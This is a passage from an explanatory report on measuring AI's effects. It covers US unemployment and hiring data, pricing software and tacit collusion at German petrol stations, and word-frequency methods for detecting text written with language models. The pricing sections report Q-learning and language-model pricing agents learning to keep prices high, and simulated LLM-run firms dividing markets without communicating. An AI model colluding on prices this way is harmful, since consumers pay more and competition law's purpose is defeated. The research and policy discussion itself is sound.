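The smallest effect that Massenkoff and McCrory could reliably detect may be larger than one point. They derive the one-point figure from the width of their confidence interval. If it marks the edge of a 95% interval, they would miss an effect of exactly that size about half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, as in the earlier examples, an effect would have to be about 1.4 points, or 600,000 people.

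An extra 425,000 unemployed would raise the national rate by 0.25 points. By Berger's count, the rate fell by 0.27 points in the six months to November 2026, enough to hide such an increase. The alarm in the opening example, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, also had a minimum detectable effect of about 0.25 points. Splitting workers by exposure therefore helps with attribution but doesn't necessarily make smaller effects detectable, because each group contains fewer survey respondents.

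Difference-in-differences would detect mass job losses. If the most exposed tenth of workers all lost their jobs, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43%, and national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%, which would be obvious without the method. The method would also detect a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed quarter's unemployment rate to 6%.

Estimates of smaller effects depend on which exposure score is used. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, tried five scores in 2025. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* reports that three showed no detectable difference in unemployment and two showed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. EIG's *All Quiet on the AI Front* adds that exposed workers were no more likely to leave the labour force or change occupation. An effect of 0.3 points is too small for Massenkoff and McCrory's method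 to confirm or rule out.

### Slower hiring instead of layoffs

The payroll and unemployment results can both be right, because a firm can shrink its junior staff without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have been hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations, while the rate at which young workers leave or lose those jobs has not risen. A graduate who never gets a first job has no previous occupation, so the Current Population Survey can't count that person among the exposed unemployed. Someone who gives up looking for work doesn't count as unemployed.

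Economists at the Dallas Fed find that young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen mainly because fewer of them move straight from outside the workforce into a job, and that layoffs contributed little. Massenkoff and McCrory find that about 2% of young workers start a job in an unexposed occupation each month, a rate that has stayed stable, while the rate for exposed occupations has fallen by about half a percentage point. The exposed rate, averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, is 14% below its 2022 level, a result that is barely statistically significant. They find no such fall among workers over 25.

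Slow hiring also affects people who have already worked. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a Cleveland Fed commentary, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations take longer to find new jobs, but they aren't losing or leaving jobs faster. Although this seems to contradict Massenkoff and McCrory, a true increase of half a percentage point would be compatible with both results.

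A simple formula shows how much hiring can slow before unemployment gives a clear signal. In a stable job market the unemployment rate is roughly

u = s / (s + f)

where s is the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find one. If s is 1% and f is 30%, unemployment is 3.2%. For it to reach 4.2%, f has to fall to about 23%. Unemployed people's chance of finding a job in a given month could therefore drop by almost a quarter before the rate rose by the one point that Massenkoff and McCrory could detect. A tripwire on hiring would be more sensitive, although surveys measure job changes less reliably than unemployment.

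AI is unlikely to explain the whole slowdown in hiring. In the Richmond Fed article *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) find that the chance of finding a job has fallen most for workers with stable careers in highly exposed occupations. But this group is too small to account for the national decline, about half of which comes from less exposed workers. They call AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor".

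The official figures on how long people have been unemployed are misleading as further evidence. The median duration rose to 12.2 weeks in November 2026, a five-year high, but Berger explains that the number of people out of work for 15 weeks or more had barely changed over the year, while the number with shorter spells had fallen. If 60 people have been looking for work for a short time and 40 for a long time, and 15 of the first group find jobs, the long-term share rises from 40% to 47%, although nobody is worse off.

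Unemployment insurance claims have the opposite gap, because they record people who have lost a job but leave out graduates who never had one. Hyman and colleagues find no statewide surge in claims from AI-exposed occupations in California up to May 2026. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. One subgroup among many may rise by chance, but these increases lasted and occurred where AI layoffs should appear first, so they deserve more weight than a one-month spike.

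Firms can also respond to AI by changing pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that base salaries have followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, though their data exclude bonuses and shares. By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. If this is right, an alarm based only on employment data would have missed the main effect.

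### Graduates of 2026 and the missing white-collar jobs

Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates could face their highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this using Current Population Survey data from June, July and August on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no spike, and no significant increase relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree.

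Fairlie and Wu also calculated an unemployment rate that includes the "sidelined unemployed", their term for graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching. This rate was nearly two points higher than the standard one, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

The result is stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate hiring than against a gradual decline like the one in the ADP data. If AI began to reduce hiring in 2023, three of the four comparison summers already include some of that reduction. The group is also broad, since new graduates become nurses and teachers as well as programmers. If AI raised unemployment by two percentage points for a third of them, the average would rise by only 0.7 points. AI may also have affected the comparison group, young people without degrees, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar split between exposed and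 unexposed work in occupations with few graduates.

The largest estimate of missing jobs uses a much older baseline. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment forward. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the trend leads to about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. That gap is more than three times the number of people who could become unemployed without Massenkoff and McCrory's method detecting it. But the missing jobs are ones that would exist if that trend had continued, and most of the people who would have filled them may be working elsewhere.

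An estimate like this is very sensitive to the trend line. The gap is 4.5% of the projected total and built up over roughly seven years, so there would be no gap if normal growth after 2019 had been about two thirds of a percentage point a year slower than the old path. Slower growth is plausible because the labour force grew only about a third as much in the year to November 2026 as in the year before, a slowdown that a trend line based on 2005 to 2019 doesn't reflect.

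A shortage of workers doesn't explain everything, though. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report's researchers say higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed to the white-collar decline.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

Those rival causes are hard to separate from AI because they affected many of the same occupations at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the pattern in the ADP data. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to decline after the first rate rise but before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have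 started the decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in other ways. The table shows the gap in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from November 2022 to June 2026. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in each estimate.

| Held constant | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
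|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates seem to make almost no difference. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists had already argued that rates affect overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. However, the test's measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected manufacturing and construction, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software firms and consultancies.

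Controlling for education halves the estimate. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be hurting graduates in particular, because language models are best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect that the economists want to measure. The two explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few occupations with similar shares of graduates but different exposure to AI.

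With all three factors held constant, the estimate is no longer statistically significant. But the standard error is 5.7, so by the same 2.49 rule, the minimum detectable effect is about 14 points. The comparison could easily miss a 10-point loss of jobs among young workers, even with millions of payroll records, because the number of occupations limits precision more than the number of workers does.

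Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. If the fall were only a correction of pandemic over-hiring, it should have stopped after 13 points, around November 2022. It continued for more than three years after that, and interest rates were steady or falling for much of that time. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also changes the estimate very little. Over-hiring probably explains the decline before ChatGPT, but not most of the later decline.

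Remote work is a stronger rival explanation, because new staff learn less when colleagues are at home, and the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a study in which Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson's team repeated the analysis as closely as they could with ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a decline. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

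A more direct test is to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. The Stanford lab summarises two such studies. In American résumé and job-advert data, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with other firms. A study in Denmark found the same age pattern as in the ADP data, but the pattern was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. The Danish result is evidence against the AI explanation, but it isn't decisive, because employees may use AI without encouragement, and firms may hire fewer juniors because of what they expect AI to do.

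Economists at official institutions increasingly think AI has had some effect. In a September Dallas Fed article, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) concludes that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it performs more efficiently than people. A moderate effect on young people's hiring, on top of damage from other causes, would explain most of the results above, but nobody has convincingly measured the size of that effect nationally.

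### Safety nets with a trigger

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, proposes "adaptive safety nets" that would tie support to data like these. The government would first ensure that existing programmes such as unemployment insurance and food aid work properly at scale. It would then define extra support, including cash, training and wage insurance, that expands automatically "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". Like Sahm's payments, this support would not have to wait for Congress to agree there was a crisis.

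Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because a tight job market gives workers more bargaining power than a cheque does. Such a programme would also need some measure of how many jobs were missing.

The main objection to OpenAI's proposal is that it leaves open who would set the thresholds and on which figures. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", so the omission is understandable, but the choice of figures strongly affects whether any payments are made. In late 2026, a trigger based on a 15% shortfall among young workers in the ADP data would have led to payments, while one based on national unemployment would not have, and one based on the American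 Community Survey might not have.

The people best placed to choose the indicator and threshold have a stake in the outcome. A government short of money would prefer an indicator that seldom moves. AI companies would prefer a high threshold if a tax on them funded the payments, and they own the usage records that observed exposure depends on. An independent statistical agency would be a better choice if it had access to those records and politicians could not pressure it.

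The words "AI-driven" also make every payment depend on whether AI caused the job loss, which economists disagree about. The simplest solution is to drop those words. Ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't depend on whether technology or a recession caused a layoff, and a safety net could likewise expand whenever unemployment rose sharply in an occupation. The cause would still matter for a tax or a restriction on AI itself. New graduates would need separate treatment because they often have no previous job on which to base a claim.

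Whoever sets the trigger should at least test it on data from before ChatGPT. Consider a rule that paid when young workers' relative employment in exposed occupations fell 10 points from its peak. The pandemic boom and its reversal would have triggered a payment by November 2022, before AI could have contributed to the fall.

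## Pricing software at German petrol stations

US jobs data don't show which firms use AI or when they began, so economists have to guess. The German petrol market offers a cleaner test of how one kind of software affects a whole market. AI-based pricing software became widely available there in 2017, only some stations adopted it, and every station has to report each price change to the authorities within a minute. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these reports to study whether the software weakened competition. The paper found that the software raised profit margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

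An owner who buys the software can't choose what the station across the road buys, so many buyers may not have intended this effect. But at least one supplier advertised its product as a way to avoid price wars.

### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Two petrol stations on the same road would both earn more if both charged more, but either can win customers by undercutting the other. If the owners agree not to undercut, they have formed a cartel, which is illegal. Tacit collusion produces the same high prices without an agreement, because each owner expects the other to match any cut.

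The faster a rival reacts, the less a station gains by cutting its price. Suppose two stations each sell 300 litres an hour at a margin of 11 cents a litre, earning €33 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent, takes all the customers and earns €60 an hour. Once the rival reacts, both stations' margins fall to 8 cents and each earns €24 an hour. If the rival takes an hour to react, the first station earns an extra €27, which it loses over the next three hours at the lower margin. If the rival takes five minutes, the station earns only an extra €2.25 and loses it within 15 minutes.

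Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple pricing programs would arrive at such strategies by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each price has proved in each situation. After every period it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

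Here s is the situation, such as the prices that both firms last charged, a is the price the program chose, and π is the profit it made. The last term is the highest value in the table for s′, the situation that followed. The number δ sets how much future profits count, and α sets how far one result changes the entry. Because the formula includes later profits, a price cut that usually starts a price war ends up with a low value, even though no term in the formula represents cooperation.

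The programs consistently came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. A price cut led to a limited period of punishment, then a gradual return to high prices. Calvano and colleagues got the same result with unequal costs or demand, with different numbers of firms, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) compares several other algorithms in two-seller markets. Prices ended up above the competitive level only when both sellers used the same "upper confidence bound" method, which favours options it has not yet tried enough to rule out. The other algorithms settled close to competitive prices.

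Q-learning is also very slow. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) mentions a learning time of about a million periods, which would be nine and a half years if each period lasted five minutes. Commercial software starts with historical data, which should shorten the learning time, but suppliers reveal so little that outsiders can't tell whether their products use Q-learning.

### Finding the stations that used the software

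Germany has collected station prices since 2013 so that drivers can find cheap petrol through websites and apps. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) describe how they used these prices most fully in a manuscript released before publication. The manuscript covers 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. For each station, they took the average weekday price of standard petrol between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m. and subtracted taxes and the wholesale price at the nearest refinery or depot. This left an average margin of 8.3 cents a litre, on a pump price of about €1.36.

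The price reports don't show which stations use pricing software, so the economists looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise the version of the paper accepted for publication in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The accepted version uses four markers: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to competitors, the reaction to crude-oil shocks and the reaction to local weather. For each marker, a statistical test finds the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. A station counts as an adopter if at least two markers changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this criterion, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

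Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a well-managed station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but affects the station's margin only through adoption. Their variable was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted the software. If headquarters helps to pay for the software, a station is more likely to get it, regardless of local conditions.

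### The rise in margins

The table compares the manuscript with the final version. Percentages are changes in the margin, which is a small part of the pump price.

| Who adopted | 2021 manuscript | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Average adopting station | +0.8 cents (9%) | about +15% |
| Station with no local competitor | no clear change | no increase |
| Only some stations in a small market | no clear change | no increase |
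| Every station in a small market | +3.2 cents (38%) | almost +40% |

"Small market" means a postcode with two stations in the manuscript, and two or three in the final version. The second row is the best evidence that the software changed competition. If the software had only improved demand forecasts, a station without competitors should have profited too.

The manuscript also finds changes in behaviour consistent with tacit collusion. In two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software, the probability that one matched the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but stations did not match price rises any faster. In markets without the software, the station that usually charged more undercut its rival on about one day in ten. This practically stopped once both stations had adopted it.

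Margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations adopted the software, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after a year or more. Only the last figure is statistically significant at the 5% level, so someone who checked after six months would have found nothing conclusive. The economists released a first version of their paper in 2020, about three years after the software spread, although the prices had been public within minutes. Detection was delayed because the effect started slowly and because it took time to work out what to look for.

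The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which presents the case as an example of AI systems colluding, uses the 2020 version's figure of 28% for two-station markets. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the notice for a talk by Ershov, gives 30% for markets of two or three. In the manuscript, both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets, so the 95% confidence interval for the 3.2-cent rise is wide, from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents.

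### Adoption was a guess

The study's main weakness is that the economists never observed a station adopting the software. A brand that moved its pricing to a central office might also start changing prices more often and reacting faster. In that case the study would have measured the effect of faster pricing, whether or not AI was involved. A trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available in Germany since the summer, but a2i told the economists that it had never been active there. Another supplier, Kalibrate, did have contracts with German brands.

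The finding that adopters respond quickly may be partly circular, because speed of response is one of the markers used to identify them. But the rise in margins remained when the economists identified adopters only by the number and size of their price changes. Speed alone also wouldn't explain why stations matched price cuts faster but not price rises. Randomly misclassifying stations would normally make the estimated effect too small, because both groups would then contain a mix of users and non-users.

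The instrumental variable, the brand's adoption share, matters more, because without it the estimated effect of adoption on margins is almost zero. The result would therefore be wrong if the brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing policy in some other way. To check this, the economists instead used the quality of local broadband, which the software needs and a brand's headquarters doesn't control. The estimated effects were similar or somewhat larger. This is fairly convincing evidence of an effect on competition, but it is less certain that AI was the cause.

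Even if AI was the cause, the study can't show whether competing stations used separate programs or bought from the same supplier. A shared supplier could coordinate prices by using data from all its customers. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities carry out a census of pricing software to find out.

### The effect on national inflation

A tripwire on German consumer prices would not have detected any of this. The calculation below uses the final version's 15% rise in margins and 20% adoption, with the average margin and pump price from the manuscript:

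- Rise in the margin at adopting stations: 0.15 × 8.3 = 1.25 cents a litre
- Rise in the pump price, including 19% value-added tax: 1.25 × 1.19 = 1.48 cents
- Average rise across all stations: 0.20 × 1.48 = 0.30 cents
- Relative to the pump price: 0.30 / 136.2 = 0.22%

This assumes that adopters sell as much petrol per station as everyone else. If petrol has a weight of 4% in the consumer price index, an assumed round figure, overall prices rise by 0.22% × 0.04, or about 0.009%, which would add a one-time 0.009 percentage points to annual inflation. Even a weight of 10% would add only 0.02 points. Germany's statistical office publishes inflation to one decimal place, so rounding alone could hide the effect.

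Suppose the gap between inflation and its baseline had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. With the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% detection power as before, the minimum detectable effect would be 0.25 points, nearly thirty times the software's effect on inflation. The software would raise the share of months with an alarm from 5% to about 6%. Even if every station in the country had adopted it and margins had risen by 40% everywhere, inflation would have risen by 0.12 points, less than half the minimum detectable effect.

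Watching petrol prices alone would do little to reveal the software's effect. In the manuscript's data, monthly station prices have a standard deviation of 8.3 cents, while the software's average effect is 0.3 cents. Oil shocks move prices far more. *Do Retailers Price Gouge During Supply Shocks?* (Brinkmann and Datta, 2026) reports a 37% rise in British fuel prices around Russia's invasion of Ukraine. With a 4% weight in the price index, a rise like that would add about 1.5 percentage points to inflation, about 170 times as much as the software.

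The station data are much more sensitive than the US unemployment data because comparing adopters with non-adopters largely cancels out oil shocks. The manuscript's estimate for the average adopter has a standard error of about 0.2 cents a litre, so by the 2.49 rule the minimum detectable effect is about 0.5 cents, or 6% of the margin. The US unemployment comparison could miss a one-third increase in the number of exposed workers without a job.

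According to the manuscript, pump prices rose by 4 cents per litre where both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing software, so a driver who bought 1,000 litres a year there paid about €40 more. National inflation figures average these drivers with millions of people who paid nothing extra.

### Language-model agents and price monitoring

Pricing agents built on large language models could have such effects sooner. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that earlier algorithms needed long training, which was a practical barrier, while language models can work in many settings from instructions in ordinary language. In the best-known experiments, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices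 rose. If this also happens in real markets, the year-long delay seen in Germany could shrink to weeks.

High prices are only one possible result. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulations in which firms run by language models, each selling several goods, divided the market between them without communicating directly. It also cites work in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, at consumers' expense.

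Laboratory results may exaggerate the danger, because most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real firms use different models, private instructions and different information, and update their systems at different times. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) notes that evidence from real markets is still scarce and mostly concerns older software. It cites the German study and research on rental housing in which a shared pricing algorithm took competitors' profits into account. Its own evidence comes from electricity markets, where competing batteries use bidding software from the same suppliers.

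Competition authorities have begun to prepare. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) lists France, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Norway and Sweden among the countries whose authorities have published policy papers on algorithms, and Canada's Competition Bureau held a consultation in 2025. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) sets out ways to audit pricing algorithms with or without access to their code, and lists authorities that employ their own data scientists. Clark and Ershov suggest testing pricing software in simulated markets before firms use it. An inspector could feed in a competitor's price cut and check whether the program retaliates to keep prices high.

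Germany already has the data for a tripwire on station margins, but it is unclear what should happen if it is triggered. In most countries, firms do not break competition law by separately adopting software that leads to tacit collusion. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested that if evidence of algorithmic collusion emerged, firms caught breaking competition law might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to the offence.

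## Word frequencies in papers and speech

Language models overuse particular words, such as "delve", "showcase" and "intricate", so their use is easier to trace than that of pricing software at German petrol stations, which economists had to infer from price movements. These words spread quickly through scientific papers after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and their spread is the clearest public evidence of AI's effect on behaviour. But a word in a paper may show only that the author used a model. It is harder to find out whether models also change how people write and speak when they aren't using one.

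### Counting excess words

During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians estimated the death toll by comparing all deaths with the number they would have expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, did the same with words. They used 15.1 million English abstracts, the short summaries at the top of papers, from the biomedical database PubMed. For each word they calculated p, the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once. They then projected the expected share for 2024, q, from 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because language models might already have affected it:

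q(2024) = p(2022) + 2 × max{p(2022) − p(2021), 0}

If a word rose from 10% of abstracts in 2021 to 11% in 2022, the formula gives 13% for 2024. If the word fell, the formula uses its 2022 level, which keeps the estimate of the excess cautious. The excess is δ = p(2024) − q(2024).

The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, or about 78,000 extra abstracts at roughly 1.5 million papers a year. If only language models caused the excess, they must have helped with at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share is higher, because many abstracts that went through a model don't contain "potential", and others would have contained it anyway. For rare words, the ratio of observed to expected frequency (p/q) is more informative. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected.

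Kobak and colleagues found 379 such style words in 2024 and combined them to detect more of the abstracts written with language models. A set of 291 rare words gave a lower bound of 13.6% for the share of such abstracts, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. The average, 13.5%, implies that language models helped write at least 200,000 papers a year.

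The lower bound was about 5% for Britain and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined, and 41% for computational papers from China. Editing may explain some of this spread, since fluent English speakers are more likely to notice and remove words like "delve".

### From a lower bound to an estimate

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened the bound with a little algebra. Let β be the share of papers written with a model's help, h the share of human-written papers that contain a given word, and m the share of model-assisted papers that do. The observed share is then

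p = (1 − β)h + βm

and solving for β gives

β = (p − h) / (m − h) ≥ (p − h) / (1 − h)

The inequality holds because m can't be more than 1. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The simple gap gives a lower bound of 17%, while the new formula gives 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%.

With a large enough set of words, nearly every model-assisted paper contains at least one, so m is close to 1 and the bound becomes an estimate. By this method, 31% of abstracts in 2024 had help from a model, more than twice the earlier lower bound. For full papers, the estimate was 89% in December 2025. This is the share of papers with any help from a model, not the share of text a model wrote. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 40%.

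The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. With the word list that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, 83% of papers contained a marker word in 2022 and 95% in 2025. The formula would give 71% if human writers had stayed at 83%, but 58% if they had drifted up to 88% on their own. In a publisher's survey in mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing, which suggests that the estimates are at least roughly right.

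### Use and influence

A person who reads thousands of model-written sentences may start to write "crucial" more often without using a chatbot. The excess-word method counts this as chatbot use. Kobak and colleagues expect such borrowing to be much smaller and slower than direct use, but they can't test this with their data.

Speech can help show whether people have adopted a model's vocabulary or are only pasting its text, since nobody can paste a sentence into a live conversation. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference presentations and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both. But people often read aloud, and these speakers may have been reading scripts that a model had polished.

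Signs of AI-written text have also appeared in parliaments. PoliticsHome counted 601 uses of "I rise to speak", a phrase ChatGPT often uses to open speeches, in the British Parliament in roughly the first eight months of 2025, up from 227 in the same months of 2023. (The 2024 count of 131 is a poor baseline because a general election interrupted the session.) *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on older British ministerial statements and model-written versions of them. The classifier flagged at least one paragraph in 2.4% of statements from 2021, before ChatGPT, and in 15.5% of those from early 2026. None of the texts disclosed any use of AI. However, the classifier was trained on text from recent models, so it may have missed text from earlier ones, which would make the rise look steeper than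 it was.

### Podcasts and academic talks

The largest study of speech is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), who have since extended their data to April 2026. They first had GPT models polish older texts and noted which words the models added. In 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, "delve" and several other favoured words became more common after ChatGPT's release. Many such talks are scripted, so the team then studied 824,634 podcast episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking and an audio classifier judged the speech to be spontaneous.

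Their baseline for each word is a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words that had followed the same trend in the six years before ChatGPT. They picked these from words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. They also left out close synonyms, because "delve" might replace a word like "explore" and make it rarer. The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was from this baseline.

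| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

In science and technology, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in "delve" runs from 22% to 63%, and none of 100 comparison words departed as sharply from its own baseline. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. The effect disappeared when Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis using 28 earlier dates as ChatGPT's supposed release. But the evidence for people in general is weak, because the rise was only 9% in the mixed sample and sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

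Scripts could still explain part of the result. The classifier is about 90% accurate. If one in ten of the remaining episodes were scripted, a 5.4-fold increase in "delve" in those episodes would produce the whole 44% rise, and "delves" rose far more than that in biomedical abstracts. Both filters also use only the middle of an episode, while the word counts cover all of it. An episode would therefore pass if the host read out an AI-written introduction ("today we delve into…") and then chatted freely.

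In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared the same 17 podcasts before and after 2022, checking sample episodes by ear. On average, 20 words associated with AI became moderately more common, while 87 synonyms showed no clear shift. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to Yakura's figure, but this was an increase from about 32 uses to 47, which could be chance. "Realm", another supposed AI word, fell significantly. "Align" rose, perhaps because the guests were discussing AI alignment. Anderson and colleagues don't settle on a cause, since several of these words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT.

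The best evidence of influence comes from an experiment that Yakura's team ran with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed anything about its vocabulary. People pick up words from one another to a similar degree, but one company's model can now have this effect on hundreds of millions of people at once. The experiment doesn't show whether the habit lasts beyond a few minutes, but together with the podcasts it makes some real influence on speech likely.

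### Why the signal is so clear

ChatGPT has an exact release date and gained 100 million users within two months. For about a year and a half, most of them used GPT-3.5, so the text they got overused the same odd words. AI's effect on jobs or output has no such clear starting date.

Vocabulary also provides thousands of time series, and the words that models don't affect can serve as a comparison group. Gray, in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), found ordinary control words in 89,617 abstracts from 2024, within 3% of the 87,318 expected. Controls were less steady in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles. Marker words were 81.8% above their projection, but four control words were 15.6% below theirs. A baseline error of that size could not explain the rise in marker words,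 but it would hide a small effect.

The kinds of words that become more common help identify the cause, and an unemployment rate offers no comparable clue. Epidemics make nouns such as "zika" and "coronavirus" more common, whereas the excess words of 2024 were almost all stylistic, and two thirds of them were verbs. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which researchers had a model paraphrase older papers and compared the resulting changes in wording with the real changes over time. The words that had changed in both were nearly all general vocabulary rather than technical terms.

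Many of these words were also very rare, so a modest number of new uses stood out. Gray found that abstracts containing two of the most telling words became six times as common in 2023, up from a base of 122 papers.

A tripwire on this indicator would have worked well. Suppose it went off when any style word's share of abstracts exceeded the projection by more than one percentage point. No word at all passed that threshold from 2013 to 2019, so there would have been no false alarms in those years. COVID words passed it from 2020, but hardly any of them were style words. If people use a word in 5% of abstracts and a model uses it in 25%, the word reaches the threshold once the model has helped with 5% of abstracts.

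A threshold set in advance would also have detected the change fairly quickly. The engineering series left its projected range in mid-2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, and part of that delay is the time it takes to review and publish a paper. But nobody had set such a threshold. *The Economist* reported on an early version of Kobak's analysis in June 2024, a year later.

The signal is weaker outside science. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. Words associated with AI became 15.1% more common on average, while matched ordinary words became 4.5% less common. The AI-associated words became less common in eight of the languages.

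### Fading markers

Geng and Trotta, in *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in abstracts after researchers publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT in March and April 2024. Less conspicuous words such as "significant" kept rising. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Of 17 marker words, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but seven of those 11 were below their old level by 2026.

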